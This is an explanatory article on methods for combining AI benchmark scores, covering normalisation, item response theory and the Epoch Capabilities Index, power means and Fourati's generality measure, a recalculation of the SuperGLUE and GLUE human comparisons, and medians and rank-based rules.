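| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task mean | Min-max before D | Min-max after D | Z-score before D | Z-score after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 63 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.27 | −0.60 |
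| D | 20 | 45 | 32.5 | | 0.16 | | −1.06 |

Adding D moves B ahead of A under both methods, even though D comes last and the scores of A and B haven't changed. A's advantage is on Task 1, where D's score of 20 widens the range from 20 points to 60. Under min-max, A's 10-point lead there was worth half the range and is now worth a sixth. B's lead on Task 2 keeps its value because D's score on that task falls within the existing range.

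A leaderboard can avoid this by fixing the limits in advance, as Artificial Analysis does for its Elo ratings, with a minimum of 500 and a maximum of 2,500.

Min-max is least reliable when there are few models. With only two, each task gives one model a 1 and the other a 0, so the average just counts wins. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) ran only four models on CALAMITA, an Italian benchmark whose 22 challenges and 95 subtasks range from translation to code generation and use different metrics. If the four models scored 84, 85, 85 and 86 on translation, a summary of the raw scores would show practically no difference, while min-max would turn them into 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Nissim and colleagues didn't set out to declare a winner, and they encouraged task-specific metrics over a single average.

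Z-scores correct for unequal ranges more thoroughly than any method described so far. Every task ends up with a standard deviation of 1, so uncorrelated tasks contribute equally to the variance of the overall score. But a task can have a small spread because the models are about equally good at it, and then most of that spread is noise.

Converting scores to z-scores before averaging can make the average noisier. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on one task and 0.5 on another, and each measured score has a random error of 2 points, which is typical of a test with 400 questions and scores around 80%. If the tasks are independent, random error makes up 7% of the variance of the mean raw score. It makes up 49% of the variance of the mean z-score, because the second task, where 94% of the variance is random error, has as much influence as the first. If all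 models tie on a task, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined.

### Gains over a baseline or over people

Accuracies and errors can be averaged together if each is first converted to a percentage gain over a baseline. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI coding agents seven machine-learning problems, with one graphics card and 40 to 120 minutes for each. Every problem came with a simple training script, whose result served as the baseline. An agent's overall score is the arithmetic mean of its seven gains, and a reduction counts as a gain on metrics where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a score of 0.302, an average gain of 30.2%.

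| Problem | Baseline | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 39% |
| Image classification | 0.343 | 0.690 | 101% |
| Image segmentation | 0.660 | 0.807 | 22% |
| Molecule classification | 0.706 | 0.775 | 10% |
| Forest type from tabular data | 0.806 | 0.970 | 20% |
| Forecasting (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 2% |
| News classification | 0.793 | 0.921 | 16% |

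Image classification accounts for 48% of the total gain. The agent improved a great deal on that problem, but the percentage gain is also large because the baseline is low. The baseline script made only five passes over the training images. If a longer baseline run had reached an accuracy of 0.5, the gain would have been 38%. One accuracy point on image classification counts 2.35 times as much as one on forest types only because the forest-types baseline is 2.35 times as high.

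The choice between accuracy and error also affects the size of the improvement here. The image classifier's accuracy doubled, but its error rate fell by only 53%. Dividing the improvement by the baseline's distance from a perfect score, instead of by the baseline score, gives (s − b)/(1 − b). This is the chance-correction formula with the baseline score in place of the chance score. If we do this for the five problems with a maximum score of 1, Opus 4.7 stays first, but GPT 5.5 narrowly overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place.

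Human performance can serve as the reference as well. A common form puts chance at 0 and people at 1:

(s − chance level)/(human score − chance level)

With a chance level of 25% and a human score of 85%, a model at 73% gets a normalised score of 0.8. If people score only 30% on another four-choice task, a model at 40% gets 3, and that one task can dominate the average. A human score may be near chance because the task is hard, but also because the annotators were careless or the questions ambiguous. The tasks with the least trustworthy human scores can therefore get the largest weights.

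### Fitting abilities instead of averaging

All these averages assume that every model has a score on every task. In practice, developers drop nearly solved tests, and nobody runs every new test on old models, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Averaging whatever scores exist favours models that were given easy tests, and restricting the comparison to shared tests may leave nothing to compare.

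Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way around this. It was designed to compare students who sat different exams. Applied to benchmarks, it gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability C equals the difficulty D should score 50%, a much weaker one close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises in between. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so a small example is easy to solve by hand.

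| Model | Old test | Middle test | New test | Mean of available scores | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (2023) | 73 | 27 | missing | 50 | 1 |
| V (2024) | 88 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 2 |
| W (2025) | missing | 73 | 27 | 50 | 3 |

The mean of the available scores is 50% for all three models, even though each newer model beats the older ones on every test they share. To fit the abilities, we set all slopes to 1. Scores of 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% have log-odds of about −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so we can set the old test's difficulty to 0.

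U's log-odds of 1 on the old test then give U an ability of 1. U's log-odds on the middle test are −1, so that test has a difficulty of 2. V has log-odds of 2 on the old test and therefore an ability of 2, which agrees with its score of 50% on the middle test. V's log-odds of −2 on the new test give that test a difficulty of 4. Both of W's scores then imply an ability of 3. The fit also predicts the missing scores: U should get about 5% on the new test and W about 95% on the old one.

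V connects the two eras because it has scores on both the old and the new test. Even if W had no score on the middle test, its score on the new test would be enough to place it on the same scale as U. Without any such overlap, the two groups of models would be on separate scales that could not be aligned.

Real scores rarely agree this neatly. Suppose W had scored 35% on the new test instead of 27%. Its score on the middle test still implies an ability of 3, but its score on the new test now implies 3.4. A least-squares fit picks the ability that minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. With the difficulties held fixed, that ability is 3.2, which predicts 77% on the middle test and 31% on the new one.

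In such a fit, a test affects the ability estimate most where its curve is steep. The curve is 25 times flatter at 99% than at 50%, so a score one point off the prediction on a nearly solved test hardly changes the estimate. Averaging log-odds uses the same curve but does the opposite, giving a point the most weight near the ceiling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores and fitted all abilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by giving one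 benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and this estimate was fairly robust. When Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median was 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. However, the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which hardly any model scores well, because all their results lie on the flat lower end of the curve.

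The current index uses the same curve, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The scale now puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

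Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI first rescales scores so that guessing gives 0, and lowers the maximum raw score where it knows a test contains errors. For example, 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors, so the maximum is 57% and a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50%. A model enters the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about ability.

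The Bayesian fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A benchmark has less influence on the models' estimated abilities if their results scatter widely around its curve. Z-scoring, by contrast, rescales a noisy task so that it counts as much as any other.

A fitted scale can still contain hidden weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence, much as VTAB's repeated use of the Clevr images increases their influence on the task mean. The fitted abilities also depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. Epoch AI warns that new data can slightly shift a model's score even if its own results haven't changed.

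Fitting abilities changes the ranking much less when every model has scores on the same tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a similar scale to benchmark results from Artificial Analysis. Within each version of the Artificial Analysis index, the fitted abilities have a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the index. The fitted scale is useful mainly because the index has changed its benchmarks several times, so its scores from 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable.

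### One number for uneven models

The main objection is that a single ability can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Suppose a coding test and a vision test have the same difficulty and slope. A model that scores 90% on coding and 10% on vision gets the same ability as one that scores 50% on both. The task mean has the same defect. The fit also treats any departure from the curve as noise, so a benchmark can lose influence just because it measures an unusual skill.

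Ho and colleagues found that some models score higher or lower on particular benchmarks than their ability predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers argue that one number per model still predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

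Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance. The first component captures about half the variance and has similar positive weights on many benchmarks. The second captures barely more than it would in random data. Models that score high on the second component are good at multi-step computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models.

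A dominant first component doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI offers two explanations that would produce much the same scores: a "deep" one, in which a single ability drives them all, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many skills because customers want them all. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding. Studies also disagree on the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Ilić (2023), who found only one.

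The single scale may be less useful for choosing between current models than its correlations with individual benchmarks suggest, because the data span years of releases. Epoch AI compared benchmarks with the ECI and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that correlation is automatic because the benchmarks are part of the index. Epoch AI also points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A newer model will usually beat a much older one at both coding and vision, even if the two skills are unrelated among models released in the same month. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing generations of models than for ranking close rivals.

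One answer is to publish several ability scores for each model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's ability using only that field's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales every field to the same overall pace. Anyone who wants a single ranking must still decide how to weight the scores.

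Another dispute is whether the scale's steps are equal. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The post *General capability* objects that measuring the speed of progress requires equal steps, whereas existing scales may only get the order of models right. Ho and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. When they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores just as well. The data therefore don't settle which curve is right, and a different curve can change the relative sizes of the steps. This uncertainty affects claims that progress is speeding up much more than it affects the order of the models.

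Missing scores also distort fitted abilities when developers leave out bad results. Suppose W in the small example would score 73% on the middle test but only 12% on the new one. With the same test difficulties, its fitted ability is 2.7 if both scores are included, but 3.0 if its developer publishes only the first. The ability rises because leaving out the second score amounts to assuming that W would have done as well on the new test as other models of that ability. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones.

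## Averages that penalise weak tasks

In the task mean, as in a fitted ability score, strong results in coding can cancel out weak ones in vision. Rescaling the scores changes how many points on one task it takes to offset a point on another, but a large enough strength can still make up for any weakness. Benchmark designers who want to limit this usually choose a geometric or harmonic mean. Both belong to the family of power means:

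M = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + sN^p)/N)^(1/p)

With an exponent p of 1, the formula gives the task mean, and with −1 it gives the harmonic mean. It is undefined at 0, but its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A lower p gives a lower result, unless all the scores are equal, in which case p has no effect.

The table compares a specialist, which scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four tasks, with a generalist, which scores 60 on all four.

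| Average | p | Specialist | Generalist | Points on a strong task that offset one point on the specialist's weak task | Weak score the specialist needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 78.1 | 60 | 0.11 | wins even with 0 |
| Task mean | 1 | 70 | 60 | 1 | wins even with 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 52.0 | 60 | 9 | 17.8 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 30 | 60 | 81 | 30 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | 60 | no number is enough | 60 |

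The specialist has the higher task mean but the lower geometric and harmonic means. The two models tie at an exponent of about 0.37. The fifth column follows from the derivative of the power mean, which is proportional to s^(p − 1) for a task with score s. A one-point gain at a score of 10 is therefore worth 9^(1 − p) points at a score of 90. Exponents above 1 favour uneven scores, and benchmarks rarely use them.

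### How much compensation to allow

Choosing the exponent means deciding how far a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another, which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the scores themselves.

The case for full compensation is that people choose models for their strengths. Someone with access to both models would use the specialist for three tasks and the generalist for the fourth, and average 82.5. That is 22.5 points above the generalist alone but only 12.5 above the specialist alone, so the specialist is the more useful of the two, which matches their ranking by task mean.

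Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much people could gain by choosing among 21 language models on 16 benchmarks. A perfect selector, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. No real selector can always identify that model. Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that builds such selectors. The 54% is also an average of the percentage reductions on the 16 benchmarks, and nearly solved benchmarks push it up. The mean error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a 36% reduction, which is still large.

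The argument changes if a single job requires all four abilities. Suppose each score is the chance of getting one part of the job right, and the parts are independent. The specialist then completes the job 7% of the time (0.9³ × 0.1) and the generalist 13% (0.6⁴). The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as this product, so it is a sensible average for such jobs.

*CrypFormBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can formally analyse cryptographic schemes, has parts that depend on each other in this way. For several tasks, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of a model's outputs that the analysis software can process and a correctness score for those outputs. A model with 90% on the first and 10% on the second gets 18%, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 50%. The lower score is reasonable because an output is useless if it fails either test. Across formal languages,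 the benchmark uses an ordinary macro-average, so a high score in one language can fully compensate for a low score in another.

Weak results also matter in web search, because a user whose search fails gains nothing from another user's success. In 2004, the US standards institute NIST ran a search evaluation with 250 topics and tried averaging the scores with a geometric mean. Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, reports that this showed promise as a way to emphasise topics with poor results appropriately. Ravana and Moffat (2008), in *Exploring Evaluation Metrics*, also found that the geometric mean handled differences in topic difficulty.

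In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that a high score on one task should not be allowed to offset a low score on another if the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line. In legal research, for example, a high score for quantitative work can't make up for a citation that nobody can trace.

Geometric and harmonic means, like the arithmetic mean, don't enforce a minimum score on each task. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in each of three categories and 40% in a fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 84, its geometric mean 79 and its harmonic mean 72. A reader couldn't tell from any of these averages that the model complies with most dangerous requests in one category. A separate pass mark for each category enforces a minimum better. If people can estimate the harm from each failure, those harms can be added together, so the right summary is an arithmetic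 mean weighted by how often each kind of request arrives and how much harm a failure causes.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Each has an index from 0 to 1, and until 2010 the overall figure was their arithmetic mean. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains that this treated the three as perfect substitutes, although people need all of them. The geometric mean replaced it, so a 1% fall in any of the three indices now has the same effect on the overall figure. The change affected countries' ranks only moderately.

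Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to the resulting trade-offs between life expectancy and income. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, an extra year of life expectancy counted as much as an extra $0.51 of income per person per year, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that adding $0.51, an increase of less than 0.3%, raised its income index by about 4%.

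In 2011, UNDP lowered the minimum income in its Human Development Index from $163 to $100 after realising that the geometric mean "degenerates in the proximity of zero". Benchmark scores near zero also produce strange trade-offs. If a model improves from 1.0% to 1.1% on one task and falls from 90% to 82% on another, its geometric mean stays almost the same.

### Fourati's measure of generality

Penalising weak tasks is appealing when a score is meant to measure generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and speed, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 gets 27% in total and GPT-5 gets 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero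 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. The speed score adds 9 points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Many models work around missing memory with long inputs or external search. Reynolds regards this as faking memory, but a user who only cares whether the work gets done might accept it. Reynolds and that user would therefore differ on how far high scores elsewhere should make up for a low memory score.

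Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes not to settle on one exponent. The measure is the average of the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

score = ½ × (the integral of M from p = −1 to p = 1)

This gives about 51 for the specialist and 60 for the generalist. Fourati applied it to the ten ability scores, using data in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's score |
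|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001, or 0.0001% of the full score. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39. Scores on Fourati's measure would also rise, from 24 to about 36 for GPT-5 and from 7 to about 12 for GPT-4. The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of 0.000001 on that scale would lower GPT-5's geometric mean to 10. No test can distinguish a memory score of 0.0001% from one of 0.000001%, so there is no evidence for preferring one floor to the other.

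The comparison between the two models is more robust than their scores, since GPT-5 scores about three times as high as GPT-4 with either the original floor or the 1% floor. Fourati defends the scores by comparing them with results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because each test has its own scale, so similar percentages could easily be a coincidence, and with a different floor they would no longer match.

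Averaging over exponents also requires a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the range. With a tiny floor, a single zero brings the power mean close to zero for nearly all negative exponents, which make up half of Fourati's range. The final score therefore can't be much more than half the arithmetic mean, or 29 for GPT-5.

Improving the weakest ability is by far the quickest way to raise a score that penalises weak tasks. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55.

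#### Weak models and hard tests

Fourati also applied the measure to four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, but it had the best result on 16 of the 17, so it also ranks first on the task mean. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on which average is used. From the same data, GPT-5.1 leads by 58.2 to 56.5 on the task mean and trails by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean.

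GPT-5.1 scores higher than Claude on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, but its geometric mean is lower because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scores 3.5 on that test, compared with Claude's 36.2. Without it, GPT-5.1's geometric mean would be 8% higher than Claude's. This weakness matters to anyone who wants a model to operate a computer, but the two ScreenSpot-Pro scores show it more clearly than the geometric mean does.

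All four models had their lowest score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, where they ranged from 0.5 to 23.4, so the minimum would rank them by that benchmark alone. A low score there reflects the difficulty of the problems more than an unusual weakness in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because a full score on each of their abilities means the level of an educated adult. On most collections of benchmarks, 20% on one test and 80% on another may be equally impressive, but the geometric mean still treats the 20% as a weakness. For the same reason, it is a poor remedy for unequal headroom.

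### Who leads on GLUE and SuperGLUE?

In January 2021, Microsoft's language model DeBERTa scored higher than humans on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Later that year, Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the results with geometric and harmonic means and reported that humans ranked first on SuperGLUE and rose from 16th place to first on GLUE. They concluded that no model had yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

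However, the change of average didn't cause the change of leader on SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as having eight scored tasks and a separate toolkit for analysing models. In Shavrina and Malykh's table, the arithmetic means cover the eight tasks, but the geometric and harmonic means also include two diagnostic tests from the toolkit. People beat DeBERTa on both tests, by 76.6 to 66.7 and by 99.5 to 93.6.

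With the scores in the same table, we can calculate every average for both sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Average | People | DeBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight scored tasks | Arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 | DeBERTa |
| Eight scored tasks | Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 | DeBERTa |
| Eight scored tasks | Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 | DeBERTa |
| All ten | Arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 | People |
| All ten | Geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 | People |
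| All ten | Harmonic | 88.0 | 86.9 | People |

DeBERTa leads on all three averages with eight tasks, and people lead on all three with ten. On the eight scored tasks, penalising weak results increases DeBERTa's lead from 0.5 points on the arithmetic mean to 1.2 on the harmonic mean, because the lowest score in either row is the human 66.85 on MultiRC, the reading-comprehension task. Shavrina and Malykh's paper prints the ten-task totals, 894.40 for people and 882.55 for DeBERTa. Dividing these by ten gives the arithmetic means, which the paper should have printed next to the geometric ones.

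The diagnostic tests also explain why two lower-ranked models, Nezha Plus and PAI Albert, swapped places. Nezha Plus is ahead on six of the eight scored tasks and tied on one, but it trails by about 18 points on each diagnostic test. There may be good reasons to count those tests, and anyone who counts them can rank humans first using the ordinary task mean.

The GLUE result seems to have a similar fault. The geometric mean of the eight columns of scores printed in the paper is 89.7 for DeBERTa and 85.1 for people, but the published geometric means are 86.25 and 86.91. The human figure fits GLUE's nine tasks, one of which has two test sets, without the benchmark's diagnostic test. DeBERTa's figure fits only with an extra score of about 53, presumably its result on that test. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on the nine tasks and found an average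 of 87.1, the same as the human arithmetic mean in Shavrina and Malykh's table. If this reconstruction is right, DeBERTa fell behind because its average included a hard test that the human average left out.

### Zeros and negative scores

Suppose each of the four tasks has 100 questions, and the specialist scores 90 on three of them but gets none right on its weak task. Its geometric mean is zero. One correct answer on the weak task raises the mean to 29 and ten raise it to 52, so the first correct answer adds more than the next nine combined.

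*CrypFormBench* uses the same constant as Fourati, 0.000001, but adds it to the denominator of the harmonic mean. This only prevents a division by zero when both scores are zero, so a model with one zero still gets zero. Fourati's floor replaces the zero itself, so a model with a zero can get a respectable average. Anyone reporting such an average should therefore give the formula as well as the constant. Shchur and colleagues address the same problem for ratios by clipping forecasting errors in fev-bench.

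A missing score can also look like a zero. In Shavrina and Malykh's table for XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the human score for sentence retrieval is 0.00001, although nobody had measured human performance on that task. The published human geometric mean of 93.21 excludes this placeholder. Including it would have lowered the mean to 1.7.

Negative scores are worse, because the geometric mean has no sensible value for them. Shavrina and Malykh point out that one of SuperGLUE's diagnostic tests uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when a model's answers tend to be the opposite of the correct ones. An odd number of negative scores makes the product negative, while an even number gives a plausible but meaningless result. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, the same as if the last two were positive. Z-scores and chance-corrected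 scores that are not cut off at zero have the same problem.

Adding a constant to every score removes the negative numbers but changes the penalty, which depends on where zero lies. Suppose the questions in all four tasks have four answer choices, and the specialist scores 90 on three tasks and guesses on the last, scoring 25. Its geometric mean is 65, so it beats the generalist's 60. After a correction for chance, the guessed task scores 0 and the specialist's geometric mean is 0, while the generalist's is 47. The corrected zero is easier to defend because it means the model shows no ability on the task. UNDP chooses the zero points of its scales on a similar principle. Its life expectancy scale, for example, starts at 20 years, below which it considers that a society could not survive.

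### Noise on low scores

The geometric mean also magnifies random error in low scores. If σi is the standard error of the score si, and the errors are independent and fairly small compared with the scores, the standard error of the geometric mean G is approximately

(G/N) × √((σ1/s1)² + (σ2/s2)² + … + (σN/sN)²)

Each error enters as a percentage of its score. With 100 questions per task, a score of 90 and a score of 10 both have a standard error of 3 points. That is 3.3% of the first score but 30% of the second. For the specialist, the formula gives

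(52.0/4) × √(3 × 0.033² + 0.3²) = 4.0

The standard error of the task mean is 1.5. All four tasks contribute equally to the variance of the task mean, but the weak task contributes 96% of the variance of the geometric mean. The harmonic mean has a standard error of about 6.8 on a score of 30.

The specialist leads the generalist by 10 points on the task mean, which is about 3.5 standard errors. The generalist leads by 8 points on the geometric mean, but this is only about 1.7 standard errors. Four hundred questions are therefore enough to establish the specialist's lead on the task mean, but too few to be confident of the generalist's lead on the geometric mean.

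Scores close to zero make this worse. On MathArena Apex, GPT-5.1 scores 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 1.6. In the geometric mean, that 0.6-point difference counts as much as the difference between 50 and 80 on another benchmark.

Adding questions reduces the standard error of a geometric mean most when they go to tasks with low scores. If the specialist's weak task had 1,000 questions and the other three still had 100 each, the standard error would fall from 4.0 to 1.4. Adding 900 questions to one of the strong tasks instead would barely change it.

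## Medians, ranks and win rates

The median is the middle score when a model's task scores are sorted, or the mean of the middle two if the number of tasks is even. Extreme scores, low or high, have almost no influence on it, whereas geometric and harmonic means give very low scores more influence than the task mean does.

Medians became common in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, because a very high score on one Atari video game can greatly raise the mean across games. Researchers rescale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1, but a program can score far above 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, score above 50 on the game James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, one score of 50 adds 0.91 to the mean,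 almost as much as playing all 55 games at human level would.

The median of 55 scores is the 28th, so an enormous score on James Bond affects it no more than a good one. But the median would also stay the same if the program scored zero on its 27 worst games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

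| Scores on eight tasks | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 50 | 6.79 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| The same, with 25 instead of 50 | 3.66 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| The same as the first row, with the three lowest scores at 0 | 6.70 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The interquartile mean leaves out a quarter of the scores at each end, while the median leaves out nearly half. The interquartile mean falls in the last row because the third-lowest score is in the middle half. It wouldn't have changed if only the two lowest scores had dropped to zero.

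Medians are also noisy. Training the same program twice gives different scores, and most papers on Atari 100k report only three or five runs. This version has 26 games and allows two to three hours of play per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five programs 100 times each and drew smaller samples from those runs to see how much the results varied. With the median, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish one of 10%. For one program, SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

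The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs. It pools the runs of all games before trimming, so with ten runs on 26 games it averages 130 scores, while the median depends on one or two games. Researchers also use it within a single task. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to repeated runs of the same program to exclude unusually lucky and unlucky ones.

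The median and interquartile mean suit Atari scores better than accuracies. An accuracy can't exceed 100%, so one extremely high score can't dominate the mean. A model's lowest and highest accuracies also often reflect how hard the tasks are. When they do, the interquartile mean leaves out the hardest tasks, which may be the only ones on which the best models differ.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer the optimality gap, for people who care about weak results. It is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1, with scores above the target counted as no shortfall. In the first row of the table it is 0.4. Every weak game adds to the gap, and a score of 50 on another game can't offset it. On the 55 Atari games, the programs ranked differently by optimality gap than by median or interquartile mean, because newer programs had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games they played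 below human level.

### From scores to places

The other way to limit extreme scores is to keep only the order of the models on each task. The table below has three models and five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 72 | 64 | 50 | 41 | 62.0 |
| B | 80 | 71 | 58 | 74 | 52 | 67.0 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 45 | 62 | 49 | 57.2 |

Five rules turn these scores into an overall ranking by comparing places instead of points.

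| Rule | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Mean of the model's places (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Binned average rank | The same, but scores in the same 5-point bin tie | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Borda count | One point for each model beaten on each task | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean win rate | Share of all comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Elimination ranking | Remove the weakest model, recount and repeat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

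With five-point bins, such as 80 to just under 85, A and B tie on the first two tasks, and each gets a rank of 1.5, the average of first and second place. Binning prevents most tiny differences from affecting the ranks, but the bin edges are arbitrary, so 79.9 and 80.0 fall in different bins while 80.0 and 84.9 tie.

Elimination rankings differ in how they pick the model to remove. The table uses the Baldwin rule, which removes the model with the lowest Borda count and is one of eight rules that Rofin and colleagues adapted from elections. C has the lowest count, 2 points, so it is removed first. A then beats B on three of the five tasks, so A wins.

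Average rank, Borda count and mean win rate put the models in the same order because they contain the same information. With N models and no ties, a model in place r beats N − r others. Over T tasks,

average rank = N − Borda count/T

mean win rate = Borda count/(T × (N − 1))

For B, these give 3 − 7/5 = 1.6 and 7/(5 × 2) = 0.7.

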